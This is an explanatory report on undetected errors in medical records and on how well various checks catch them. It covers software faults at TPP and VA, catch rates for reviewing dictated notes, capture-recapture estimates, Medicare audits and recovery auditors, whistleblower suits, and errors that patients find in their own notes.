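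TPP identified the errors in April 2016, about seven years after they began. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that TPP disabled the calculator on the orders of the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, after pop-up messages had warned GPs of possible inaccuracies for some months. TPP estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. The MHRA (2016) announced in June that TPP had fixed the problem and described the overall risk to patients as low.

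A GP had little chance of spotting a wrong score without redoing the calculation. Suppose a patient's true risk is 11%, but the translation drops one of her conditions and the calculator shows 9%. Both are ordinary results. But since 2014, national guidance has recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, above a risk of 10% if lifestyle changes are not enough. With a score of 9%, she would not be offered one. NHS England wrote in its letter that the average difference between old and new scores was fairly small and that the main danger was to patients near a threshold.

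Recalculating the scores could not show exactly who had received the wrong treatment. The new scores used each patient's current age and health, so a change could reflect the software error, the passage of time or both. If a patient on a statin now scored below 10%, the original score might have been too high, or the drug might have worked. NHS England (2017) later offered practices £6.50 per affected patient towards the cost of reassessment, until October 2017.

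At VA, the fault was in the software that sent the data. VA gives every medicine an identification number. When a hospital on the new record system prescribes a drug, that system sends the drug's number to a shared database. Hospitals on the old system use the database to check whether a new prescription would duplicate or interact with the patient's other drugs, or cause an allergic reaction.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) found that an error in code written by Oracle Health (formerly Cerner) attached wrong numbers to some prescriptions. This happened when VA's mail-order pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together. Patients received the right medicines, and their records in the new system were correct, but the shared database listed the wrong drug.

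The fault lasted from October 2020 until April 2023. Staff discovered it on 31 March 2023, when a prescriber at an old-system hospital received a drug interaction warning that staff recognised as false. This was lucky, because a wrong number can also suppress a real warning. That error is more dangerous, and staff could not have noticed it because the prescriber sees the same screen as for a safe prescription.

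Oracle Health corrected the code within a week, but the fix did not repair the data already stored for about 120,000 patients. VA first asked the company to resend the data, then withdrew the request and waited for the old prescriptions to expire. About 67,000 of these patients had also received prescriptions at old-system hospitals, and VA did not know whether any of them had been harmed.

While tracing the fault, VA found other errors in the shared database. Some prescriptions and allergies were missing or appeared twice, and some discontinued drugs still appeared as active. By September 2023, VA considered about 250,000 patients to be at risk. That figure covers everyone with a prescription or allergy recorded at a new-system site, so it is an upper limit on the number of patients with wrong records.

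One patient at risk needed prednisone, a steroid, every day for life to replace a missing hormone. In spring 2023 the patient entered a residential programme at a site that still used the old system, where the staff's data did not include the latest prednisone prescription. A pharmacist and then a nurse practitioner reviewed the medicines with the patient, who had a brain injury and could not explain all of them. Neither prescribed prednisone. Both checks failed because they relied on the same incomplete data and the same patient's memory. On the fifth day the patient felt faint, told a nurse about the missing drug and found the prescription on a mobile phone. An emergency department supplied the prednisone that day.

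Before the new system went live, testers confirmed that it sent data to the shared database, but not that users of the old system saw the right information. After the discovery, VA asked clinicians to check for interactions by hand when treating patients from new-system sites, but it had no way to confirm that they received or followed the instruction. VA told the inspectors that it planned to deactivate the last of the wrongly numbered prescriptions in August 2024 and to start sending the missing data through a redesigned interface in February 2025.

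### Why lost items stay lost

When an order or letter goes missing, the sender has good reason to think it was dealt with. VA's clinicians saw that their orders had been placed successfully, and the GPs who forwarded letters had no reason to expect a reply. The recipient can't tell a missing order or letter from one that was never sent. Support staff or clerks in between may see the orders or letters piling up, but they are not treating the patients and don't know who is waiting.

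The patient is often the only person who knows both that a doctor ordered a scan and that nobody has called to arrange it. This is probably why radiology patients exposed the unknown queue in four days. But patients can't ask about a letter between doctors that nobody told them about, and someone who is confused or suicidal may not follow up on a missed appointment.

### Reconciling what was sent with what happened

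*Reconciliation* lets somebody compare what was sent with what happened to it. The sender numbers every item, and each item must reach a recorded end state by a deadline. For an order, the end state could be that a department carried it out, somebody cancelled it and gave a reason, or the software returned it to the clinician. The number of items in these end states must equal the number sent.

Suppose a clinic sends 200 orders in a day, all of them due within two weeks.

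| Status after two weeks | Orders |
|---|---|
| Carried out | 171 |
| Cancelled, with a reason | 12 |
| Returned to the clinician for correction | 8 |
| **Total with an end state** | **191** |
| **Sent** | **200** |
| **Unaccounted for** | **9** |

The clinic now knows that nine orders are missing and can use their order numbers to identify which patients to call. "Received" and "waiting" do not count as end states, because if they did, an order could sit in the unknown queue indefinitely without causing a mismatch.

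The clinic has to match individual order numbers as well as totals. If it sends 200 orders, and one disappears while another arrives twice, the radiology department will still receive 200. The totals will agree even though one patient is not getting a scan.

A daily comparison of signed orders with those the departments received would have revealed the gap at Mann-Grandstaff almost immediately, because orders began entering the queue as soon as the system went live. NHS SBS would have had to log each letter on arrival to make such a comparison, and would still have missed letters lost in the post. This kind of check covers an item only once someone has recorded it, so it also misses an order that a doctor meant to place but forgot.

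Reconciliation can catch nearly all lost orders, but it cannot detect an item that arrives but is wrong. If three of the 171 completed orders were for X-rays of the left knee when the patient's right knee hurt, the count would still balance, because all three orders have an end state. Reconciliation would also have missed the QRISK2 errors, because the calculator returned a score each time, and the wrong drug numbers, because those prescriptions reached the shared database. A note filed in the wrong patient's record, an error that patients sometimes report, also counts as delivered.

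To find such errors, somebody has to compare the content at both ends. For QRISK2, testers could have calculated each patient's score twice, once with data from the record and once with details typed in by hand. If the translation errors changed 2% of scores, a random sample of 150 patients would have had a 95% chance of including at least one changed score (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95).

A larger sample does not help if the test never creates the conditions for the fault. VA's drug numbers went wrong only when the mail-order pharmacy processed prescriptions together, so a test that sent them one at a time would have passed however many it sent. To catch the error, testers would have had to send several prescriptions for one patient through the mail-order pharmacy, then open that patient's record at a hospital still using the old system and read the list of drugs.

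## What review before signing removes

Somebody has to compare a signed note with the recording to find out whether it matches what was dictated. Zhou and colleagues did this for 217 notes. They also kept the versions in between, so their study shows roughly how many errors each reader removed.

### 217 notes at three stages

The notes came from 144 physicians at two American health systems who used back-end dictation in 2016. Software drafted each note, a transcriptionist edited the draft using the recording, and the physician signed it. The reference standard was a student's transcript of the audio. Annotators marked the words mistakenly added, dropped or changed in each version. Two practising physicians decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change a reader's interpretation of the note and so affect care, billing or a lawsuit.

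| Version | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors (7,700 of 8,161) and 91% of the significant ones (427 of 468). The physicians then removed 29% of the remaining errors (133 of 461) and 49% of the significant ones (20 of 41). The 49% is uncertain because it is based on only 41 errors, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 34% to 64%. These rates use the overall totals because the study gives two counts for office notes after the transcriptionist, 239 and 128, and only 128 agrees with the overall total.

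These catch rates are net of any errors the readers added. If the physicians had corrected 163 errors and introduced 30, the count would still have fallen by 133, but their true catch rate would have been 35%.

Physicians often write new text while they review. Lybarger, Ostendorf and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes*, compared the drafts and final versions of 649 hospital notes that nine physicians had dictated on rounds and edited later. The physicians added 40% of the words in the final notes during editing. Most of those words were in longer passages, such as test results or treatment plans, and only 6% of the final words came from short edits such as corrections.

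In the study by Zhou and colleagues, physicians added information to 59 notes and deleted some from 37. The recording could not show whether those changes were right. A transcriptionist who hears "left leg" has no reason to type anything else, and if the physician had dictated the wrong leg and corrected it before signing, the correction would not count towards the 29%. The physician's review may therefore be more valuable than its catch rate suggests.

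### Errors that read well

Speech-recognition software can produce only words that are in its dictionary, so its mistakes are correctly spelled and a spellchecker doesn't flag them. *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* (Zhou, 2019), the final report of the same research project, distinguishes errors that don't fit the words around them from errors that conflict only with the rest of the note. "There is no facial Miami" is an error of the first kind, where the physician had said "hypomimia", a loss of facial expression. "She is on Lasix" is an error of the second kind. It is a normal sentence about a diuretic, and a reader would question it only after noticing that the patient has bipolar disorder and should be on lithium.

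Several of the software's errors in the 217 notes were of the second kind. It changed "disagreed" with a recommendation to "did agree", and an "inadequate" evaluation to rule out a tumour to "adequate". It also dropped three medicine allergies from a list of four. The omission of "as needed" from the opioid order was another error of this kind.

Some obvious errors remained in the signed notes. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another error left in a signed note was "grown mass" instead of "groin mass". Physicians who sign a note with question marks in a sentence have probably not read that sentence, so they would have missed a subtle error there too.

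### Why the transcriptionists removed more

The transcriptionists' most obvious advantage was that they could replay a doubtful phrase in the recording, while a physician reading the text had to rely on memory and medical judgement. Half of the physicians signed more than 23 hours after the transcription came back, and one took 146 days. Zhou and colleagues call this delay before signing "review time", but nobody recorded how long the physicians spent reading.

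Checking against the recording may also have slightly undercounted the transcriptionists' errors, because the student who prepared the reference transcript had the transcriptionist's version available while listening. If both misheard a word in the same way, the error was not counted.

Transcriptionists also had training in this work and time set aside for it, whereas physicians fitted it around their patients. Both health systems used the same speech-recognition product, but transcriptionists reduced errors per 100 words from 7.6 to 0.3 at one and from 6.6 to 0.7 at the other. Differences in staff, working conditions or the notes themselves could explain the difference in remaining errors.

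The physicians' results varied even more. They removed 59% of the remaining errors in office notes, but only 16% in discharge summaries and 19% in operative notes. Medication errors fell from 15 to 6, while errors about the physical examination stayed at 15. These counts are small, but they are consistent with physicians checking the medications and skimming the rest.

The two groups also faced different errors. Transcriptionists saw all the errors in the raw draft, including the obvious ones, while physicians saw only those the transcriptionists had missed. This alone could produce the difference in catch rates. For example, a draft might contain 945 easy errors and 55 hard ones, and each reader might remove 99% of the easy errors and 15% of the hard ones they see.

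| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 945 | 55 | 1,000 | |
| After the first reading | 9 | 47 | 56 | 94% |
| After the second reading | 0 | 40 | 40 | 29% |

The same reader, working equally carefully both times, would get the rates that Zhou and colleagues found for transcriptionists and physicians, so the fall from 94% to 29% does not prove that physicians were careless. The leftover question marks are better evidence of carelessness, because they were easy to see. An experiment to separate the explanations would need transcriptionists and physicians to correct the same drafts, with and without the recording, given the same amount of time.

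### Checking text without the recording

Software offers a partial test of how many errors a reader can find from the text alone. Zhou's team trained a statistical model on 137,247 office notes to identify common word sequences, then used it to flag sentences with unusual ones. It flagged 93% of the sentences that contained an error, and 72% of its flags were correct.

Those results came from a test set in which about half of the sentences had errors. The model also flagged about 35% of the correct sentences, which matters more when errors are rare. If one sentence in 20 is wrong, 1,000 sentences contain 50 errors. The model would flag about 46 of them along with 330 correct sentences, so only about one flag in eight would be right. A reviewer who sees about seven false alarms for each real error may soon start to dismiss every flag.

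The team also tried a model that compared each word with the subject of the whole note, as a reader must do to notice the wrong drug in a note about bipolar disorder. The model found only 23% of the faulty sentences, and 26% of its flags were correct.

Language models can rewrite a transcript as well as flag its errors, but rewriting can damage text that was right. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compares models that correct transcripts with and without the audio. The models without audio changed correct words into wrong ones, even though their instructions were more cautious. Those instructions also ruled out some edits that the models with audio could make, so the comparison exaggerates how much the audio helped models repair errors. The paper therefore treats its estimate of that benefit as an upper limit.

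### Physicians who correct their own dictation

By 2019, both health systems in Zhou's project had moved mainly to front-end dictation, which leaves all the editing to the physician. To study this, the researchers filmed ten Boston physicians dictating notes about fictional patients. The software made 63 errors, and the physicians corrected 37 (59%) and left 26.

All 26 remaining errors were in non-medical words, including pronouns and negations. The physicians had corrected all eight errors in medical terms but only 29 of the other 55. If both kinds of error were equally easy to catch, the chance of all eight medical errors being among those corrected would be about 1 in 100. Errors in small words can still matter as much as errors in drug names, since a stray "no" can reverse a finding.

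The physicians were also wrong about which errors were most common. When asked, eight of the ten mentioned names and six mentioned medicines. On the videos, pronouns and articles accounted for 20 of the 63 errors, and medical terms and abbreviations for six. A reviewer who expects the software to get drug names wrong will check those and read past "he" and "she". More recent software still has trouble with short words, numbers, and left and right, according to the review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*.

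The same ten physicians also typed notes, where they corrected 678 errors and left 57, a catch rate of 92%. Many typing errors were simple slips that a writer sees and fixes at once. Since the physicians were the same, the gap between 92% and 59% suggests that the kind of error matters at least as much as the reader's diligence.

Authors can remove more than 59% of the errors in dictated text. Peivandi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes*, asked 70 nurses in Iran to dictate admission notes with two speech-recognition programs and then correct them. The nurses removed 95% of the errors from one program and 97% from the other, as good as the transcriptionists' result. They had explicit instructions to look for errors, and neither program was designed for medical language, so many mistakes were probably conspicuous. The result supports the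 idea that a first reading scores well because it removes the easy errors.

A study at a Cape Town hospital suggests that, in routine work, the way a report is produced still affects how many errors remain after signing. Radiologists there could either dictate to software and edit the text themselves, or record their dictation for a transcriptionist and check the typed report before signing. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) compared 300 signed reports of each kind. Errors remained in 25.6% of the self-edited reports and 9.3% of the typed ones, and clinically significant errors in 9.6% and 2.3%. Four years later, 24.3% of self-edited reports still had errors, so experience with the software had made little difference.

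But du Toit and colleagues counted errors only in the signed reports. The transcriptionists may have made fewer mistakes than the software before review, in which case the gap is weak evidence of how well the radiologists reviewed. One observer judged the reports from their text, and so could easily have counted a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning as correct.

### Estimating what every reader missed

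A catch rate is accurate only if the count of errors behind it is accurate, and annotators miss errors too. If two people search the same text separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

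Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the version for texts, which the mathematician George Pólya proposed in the 1970s. Let N be the unknown number of errors. The first reader finds a share p of them and the second a share q, so they find about a = pN and b = qN errors. If the readers work independently, the second finds the same share q of the errors the first found as of all the others. The number they both find is then about c = pqN, and

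ab/c = (pN × qN)/(pqN) = N.

Two annotators marked 33 documents for Zhou and colleagues. Both found the same 171 errors (c), and only one of them found each of another 158. If those 158 were split evenly, each annotator found 250 errors (a and b), which gives an estimated total of about 365. Together they found 329, so both missed about 36. An uneven split changes this estimate only slightly. If one annotator alone found 100 and the other 58, it falls to 34.

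Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, give a refined formula that also measures the uncertainty due to chance. With it, the estimate is about 37 missed errors, with a standard deviation of 9. Zhou and colleagues report that each annotator missed an average of 21.7% of the errors the other found, which is hard to reconcile with the counts, because 79 out of 250 is 32%. If 21.7% were correct, the two would have found about 266 different errors in total, not 329.

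The estimate assumes that the annotators find errors independently of each other and that every error is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold here. The next table divides the errors into an easy group, of which each annotator finds 80%, and a hard group, of which each finds 20%.

| | Errors present | Found by both | Found by one | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 252 | 161 | 81 | 10 |
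| Hard errors | 242 | 10 | 77 | 155 |
| Total | 494 | 171 | 158 | 165 |

The annotators' results would be the same, but they would have missed 165 errors instead of 36. Most of the errors they both found would be easy ones, which makes both annotators look more thorough than they are. Errors that neither could ever notice would not affect the estimate, however many there were. Webster and Kemp therefore advise treating the estimate as a lower bound when some items are harder to find than others.

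The estimate could also be too high, because transcriptionists often reword a sentence without changing its meaning, and an annotator may mark that as an error. If 50 of the 158 errors marked by only one annotator were harmless rewordings, and the rest were split evenly between the two annotators, the estimated number of errors missed by both would fall from 36 to about 17.

Two readers' results cannot show whether the readers are independent, because the results consist of only three numbers and the formula uses all of them. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count patients in this way, says that testing for dependence requires at least one more source than the number being tested, and recommends at least three. In software engineering, where inspectors search design documents for defects, *Predicting Defect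 Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a usable estimate. Extra readers help only if they can see different things, since four people who read a signed note without the recording would all accept the opioid prescription.

The annotators' misses also affect the main results. The researchers did not require both annotators to mark all 651 documents (217 notes in three versions), so many of the counts probably depend on one person. If that person found 68% of the errors at every stage, based on 250 out of 365, the signed notes contained about 480 errors instead of 328. The catch rates would stay the same, because the counts before and after each review would be too low by the same proportion. But the errors that survived two rounds of review were probably also harder for an annotator to spot. If the annotators found 95% of the errors in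 the drafts but only 70% of those left by the transcriptionists, the transcriptionists' catch rate would fall only from 94% to 92%, while the number of errors they left would rise from 461 to about 660.

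## What audits, payers and patients found later

After a clinician signs a note, other people and programs may still catch its errors. An insurer's software screens the claim, auditors may ask for the chart years later, and the patient may read the note. Most of these checks exist to protect payments. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) say that systems for checking the accuracy of notes are almost nonexistent.

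### Automated claim edits

An edit is a rule that a payer's software applies to a claim before payment. The Medicare Code Editor's tests of code validity and age are edits. Other edits reject pairs of procedures that a surgeon should not bill together, or limit how often one patient can receive a service in a day. Auditors read only a small share of charts, but the software applies the same edits to every claim, at very little cost to the payer per claim.

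But the software checks a claim only against reference tables, the claim's other entries and sometimes earlier claims, so it doesn't catch a plausible wrong code like the one for Mr Hall's heart attack.

A claim edit can even turn a visible gap into a silent error of meaning. Suppose an insurer rejects a claim because the code doesn't state which knee was injured. A biller who picks "left" without opening the chart will satisfy the edit but be wrong about half the time.

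Payers usually report the results of claim edits as money not paid out. That figure doesn't measure the share of errors that the edits catch, because nobody reads the charts behind the claims that pass. It can also overstate the savings, since a provider may correct a rejected claim and then be paid.

### Medicare's yearly sample

A government contractor reviews a random sample of claims each year to estimate how much traditional Medicare pays in error. It asks the providers for the supporting records and checks whether they justify the payment under Medicare's rules. The government pays for the review, but providers have to find and send the records.

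CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) estimates that 6.55% of traditional Medicare payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper, down from 7.66% the year before. For Medicare Advantage, which CMS reviews separately, the estimated rate rose from 5.61% to 6.09%, or $23.67 billion. Including the drug benefit, the estimated total for Medicare was $56.7 billion.

That sum is a total of improper payments, not the cost of false records. MedPAC (2026) defines improper payments as those that break Medicare's policies and those for which there is too little information to tell whether they do. The total includes underpayments as well as overpayments. CMS explains that most improper payments across its programmes were cases in which the reviewer could not decide whether the payment was proper because the paperwork was insufficient.

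The measure can therefore count a payment as improper when the care took place, and can miss a false statement in a record. If Mr Hall had his chest X-ray but the hospital can't produce the doctor's signed order, the payment may count as improper. If his signed note wrongly describes a recent heart attack, the reviewer will find that the note supports code I21.9 and count the payment as proper.

Medicaid's improper payment rate was 6.12%, and insufficient documentation accounted for 77.17% of the money paid improperly. The other 22.83% amounts to about 1.4% of Medicaid spending (0.0612 × 0.2283). In the related programme for children, the overall rate was only slightly higher, at 7.05%, but insufficient documentation accounted for a smaller share, 56.07%, so improper payments with other causes made up about 3.1% of spending.

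Even these remainders don't measure how often records were false, because they include payments for which a state skipped an administrative step. Some of the undocumented payments may also have been for care that nobody gave. In Medicare Advantage, most improper payments arose because the insurer's documents did not support a diagnosis it had reported. These errors are closer to miscoding, but a patient can have diabetes even if the documents the insurer sends don't mention it.

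### Recovery auditors

Medicare also hires companies, called recovery auditors, to find individual payments it should correct. The auditors use data analysis to pick claims that look wrong. Some errors, such as a second bill for the same operation, are clear from the claim alone. For others, the auditor asks for the chart and compares the claim with it.

Medicare pays these companies a percentage of each overpayment they recover and each underpayment they identify, and they must return the fee if the provider wins an appeal. This affects which charts they read. Suppose the fee is 10% and reading a chart costs $50. A false complication that raised the payment for a pneumonia stay by $3,500 would earn the company $350, so reading such charts would cover its cost if at least one in seven contained an error of that size. Billing an office visit one level too high might add only $30 to the payment.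 Finding that error would earn the company $3, so it would lose money even if every chart it read contained one.

An ambient scribe could raise the billing level of many office visits by one, and an auditor paid in this way has little reason to look for that change. The error rate among reviewed claims is also a poor guide to the rate among all claims, because the auditors choose suspicious ones to review.

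Some disputes can arise even when both sides accept every fact in the chart. Hospitals and recovery auditors, for example, have often argued over whether a patient needed admission or could have stayed under observation as an outpatient.

### Audits of Medicare Advantage diagnoses

CMS uses a separate programme, Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV), to audit the diagnoses that raise payments to private insurers. CMS selects a sample of an insurer's members and asks for their medical records. Reviewers check whether the records support the diagnoses the insurer reported. CMS pays for the review, and insurers and clinics pay to collect the records.

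How much such an audit recovers depends on *extrapolation*, which means applying the sample's error rate to everyone covered by the contract. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* gives the example of a $1 billion contract in which reviewers cannot confirm 5% of the sampled diagnoses. CMS would recover $50 million with extrapolation. Without it, CMS could recover only what it overpaid for the sampled members, or about $120,000 for a sample of 200 members at $12,000 each (200 × $12,000 × 0.05).

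Groom's example is too simple because part of each payment depends on age and sex, not diagnoses. If diagnoses accounted for 60% of the payments, the same error rate would justify recovering about $30 million. The error rate is also only an estimate, since ten unsupported diagnoses in a random sample of 200 would be consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 9%.

A 2023 CMS rule allowed extrapolation, but a federal court in Texas struck it down on 25 September 2025 in a case brought by the insurer Humana. Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* reports that the court sent the matter back to CMS. The judge found that insurers had relied on CMS's earlier position and could face enormous unforeseen costs.

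Part of the dispute concerned errors in traditional Medicare's own data, which CMS uses to calculate how much each diagnosis adds to a payment. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have a code for heart failure. Ninety have the disease and cost an extra $4,000 each, and ten don't have it and cost nothing extra. The average extra cost is $3,600, so CMS pays $3,600 for the code. If auditors then remove every unsupported code from a private plan, the plan will receive $3,600 for each patient who costs an extra $4,000. Insurers wanted CMS to allow for this when calculating what they owed, as it had once said it would.

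The argument justifies only a limited allowance. If 10 of a plan's 100 heart failure codes are unsupported, the plan receives $360,000, which is what its 90 patients who do have heart failure cost. If 20 are unsupported, it still receives $360,000, but the 80 patients who have the condition cost $320,000, so the plan owes the government $40,000.

The audits also take place long after the visits. In May 2025 CMS announced that it would speed up its audits for payment years 2018 to 2024. RISE's *CMS update* reports that CMS later adjusted the plan because of concerns about workload, timing and transparency. *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*, a notice from AHCA/NCAL, an association of nursing homes and assisted-living providers, says CMS expected to begin the audits for 2020 as early as February 2026. Payments for 2020 depend on diagnoses from 2019, so the reviewers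 would be reading notes more than six years old. CMS had still not collected the money it was seeking for 2011 to 2013.

On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed new rules for the audits. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports CMS's estimate that the changes could bring in about $9 billion for each payment year. That is about half of the $17 billion a year that federal estimates attribute to unsupported diagnoses. CMS is accepting comments on the proposal until 19 January 2027.

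*CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the audit changes are part of a larger proposal that CMS expects to save $90 billion over ten years. The proposal would also require private Medicare plans to report providers they suspect of fraud. CMS could save that much without learning how many patients have a false diagnosis in their records.

CMS can also pressure an insurer directly. Schulte (2026) reports in *Medicare Advantage Company Pays $342M to Government in Midst of Billing Probe* that Elevance Health paid CMS $342 million after the agency threatened to stop the company's plans from enrolling new members. A payment of that size may change how a company codes, but it doesn't identify which patients' records are wrong.

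### Whistleblowers and incident reports

People inside an organisation can know things that aren't in the chart. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over false claims and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The defendant may have to pay three times the government's loss. Whistleblowers and their lawyers often pay the early costs, and the government may take over the case.

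A whistleblower can compare an organisation's claims with its instructions, emails and meetings, which can help an investigator tell fraud from error. But evidence about a practice does not prove that particular codes are false. The special master identified this weakness in Benjamin Poehling's suit against UnitedHealth 14 years after the suit began.

*Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, says that federal enforcement of the False Claims Act in Medicare Advantage continues to accelerate. More lawsuits will not necessarily uncover more unintentional errors, because the Act covers only people who know that a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out or recklessly disregard the truth. If a scribe slightly overstates thousands of visits and nobody notices, there is no knowing violation for an employee to report.

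Incident reports work differently because they don't require anyone to have done wrong. A staff member compares what they saw with what they expected and reports something that went wrong or nearly did. The hospital pays people to read the reports and investigate. VA discovered its lost radiology orders and wrong drug numbers in roughly this way.

These reports provide cases to investigate, but not an error rate. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 silent errors a year, and staff notice 2% of them and report half of those. The hospital receives ten reports. If a campaign then persuades staff to report everything they notice, the hospital receives 20 reports the next year, although the number of errors hasn't changed. Nobody notices or reports the other 980 errors in either year.

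### Patients as checkers

Patients know things about their lives and visits that an auditor can't learn from the chart. Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three American health systems in 2017 and asked whether they had ever found a mistake in their visit notes, not counting misspellings. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found one, and another 13.1% weren't sure.

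Among readers who had found a mistake, 42.3% called the worst one serious, including 9.9% who called it very serious. These groups made up 8.9% and 2.1% of all the readers.

The researchers classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The largest groups concerned diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%), and medicines or allergies (14.0%). One patient had early-stage breast cancer, but the note read "disseminated cancer", and another doctor offered condolences. Another patient's doctor had read only the summary of a pathology report, which listed two cancerous lymph nodes. The patient noticed that the detailed report listed three.

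Some of the reports match what observers and actors had found by other means. Of the 356 reports, 24 (6.7%) concerned the physical examination, including wrong findings and examinations that the patient said never happened. Another 24 concerned advice or conversations that the note recorded but the patient said had not taken place. In 23 reports (6.5%), the note contained another patient's information, and 12 (3.4%) involved confusion between left and right.

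These percentages cover only the mistakes patients considered very serious, so they do not show how common each kind is. For example, observers in emergency departments could not confirm nearly half of the documented examinations, but a patient who reads that her ears were normal, when nobody examined them, may not think the error worth mentioning.

The 21.1% is also a share of patients, not notes. Among people who had read only one note in the past year, 9.9% had found a mistake. If each note independently had a 10% chance of containing a mistake the patient would notice, about 34% of people who read four notes would find at least one (1 − 0.9⁴). Among people who had read four or more, 27.0% had found one. This may be lower because mistakes are concentrated in certain patients' records, where clinicians may copy the same false statement from note to note. The comparison is rough because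 the survey asked about mistakes patients had ever found but counted only the notes they had read in the past year.

#### Who answered and who reported less

Only 21.7% of the 136,815 people invited answered the survey, and people who had found a mistake may have been more willing to answer. Even if nobody else had found one, the 4,830 who reported mistakes would be 3.5% of everyone invited. Nobody checked the reports against the charts, and some may reflect disagreements between patient and doctor. But checking the charts would not have settled many of these cases, because the patient's complaint was that the chart was wrong.

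Among people with no more than a high school education, 12.0% reported mistakes in their notes, compared with 25.6% of those with a master's degree or doctorate. Among people who worked in health care, 30.9% reported mistakes, compared with 19.4% of those who didn't. Health care workers' own notes are unlikely to be so much worse than other people's, so many patients without medical training probably overlook mistakes that a trained reader would see.

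After adjustment for education, health and other differences, people who spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to report a serious mistake than those who spoke English. Asian patients were 37% less likely to report one than white patients, while Black and white patients did not differ significantly. People in fair or poor health were 89% more likely to report one than healthier people, which may be useful because errors in their records can do more damage.

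Lear, Freise and colleagues (2022) surveyed 445 users of a London-based records portal for *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*. Only 40.7% said they definitely understood what they saw there, and 17.8% had noticed errors. In an earlier pilot on the same portal, *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, Freise, Neves and colleagues (2021) asked only about the current session, and 12.4% of 210 responses mentioned an error. One person had found a blood glucose result that seemed to belong to somebody else.

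#### From noticing to correcting

A patient who notices an error still has to tell someone. In January 2022, a survey on Sweden's national patient portal asked people who opened their records about errors and missing information. Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,334 responses in *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care*. Among people who had recently received mental health care, 50.7% reported errors and 34.8% reported missing information, compared with 36.0% and 26.4% of other patients.

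These rates are higher than the American ones, but the surveys aren't comparable. The Swedish question covered the whole record, and most respondents had opened theirs at least ten times in the past year.

Among the Swedish patients who had found an error or omission, 41.3% of those with mental health care and 42.2% of the others did nothing about it. About 43% of the two groups combined told a health professional at the next visit or phoned the clinic. About half of the mental health patients who found errors rated the worst one very important, though many of those who did nothing may have considered the problem trivial. Patients could not request a correction through the portal.

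Patients' unwillingness in principle to report or correct errors does not seem to be the main obstacle. In the British survey by Lear and colleagues, 61.1% wanted to be able to report an error to their health professionals, and another 20.4% were willing to correct it themselves. But native English speakers were more willing than others to do either.

Reporting an error does not guarantee a correction either. Some of the American patients said their doctor fixed the mistake at once. Others described months of effort, and some received no reply or were told the record could not be changed. One patient complained that a note recorded appointments as missed when the clinic had cancelled them, but the note stayed as it was.

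The catch rate for patients is therefore the product of several probabilities. Suppose half of patients read the note, 40% of those recognise a particular error, 58% of those act on it (the Swedish figure), and staff correct 70% of the errors that patients raise. The catch rate is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.58 × 0.7, or about 8%. Even if every reader recognised the error, the rate would be only about 20%. All these numbers except the Swedish figure are invented, and no study has measured the whole process from reading to correction.

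### Which checks caught which errors

The table below compares four checks across five kinds of error. "Audit" means comparing a claim with the chart. "Partly caught" means there is evidence that the check catches some of these errors, but not all. "Missed" means the check lacks the information needed to catch the error. "Unmeasured" means nobody has counted how many errors the check removes, even if studies have counted how many remain.

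| Error | Signing | Claim edit | Audit | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | Unmeasured | Partly caught | Caught, if the chart is right and an auditor reads it | Partly caught |
| Inflated code | Unmeasured | Missed | Partly caught | Unmeasured |
| False template text | Unmeasured | Missed | Missed | Partly caught |
| Lost order | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly caught |
| Transcription error | Partly caught | Missed | Unmeasured | Partly caught |

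Signing is the only step with a measured catch rate, and that rate covers only transcription errors. Physicians removed 29% of those that reached them. The patient column comes from individual cases. For example, one person in the American survey saw a doctor for a cold and later found a record of a test for sexually transmitted infections, which turned out to be a wrong code. Patients who report that a record names the wrong eye or breast also can't tell whether the mistake came from dictation.

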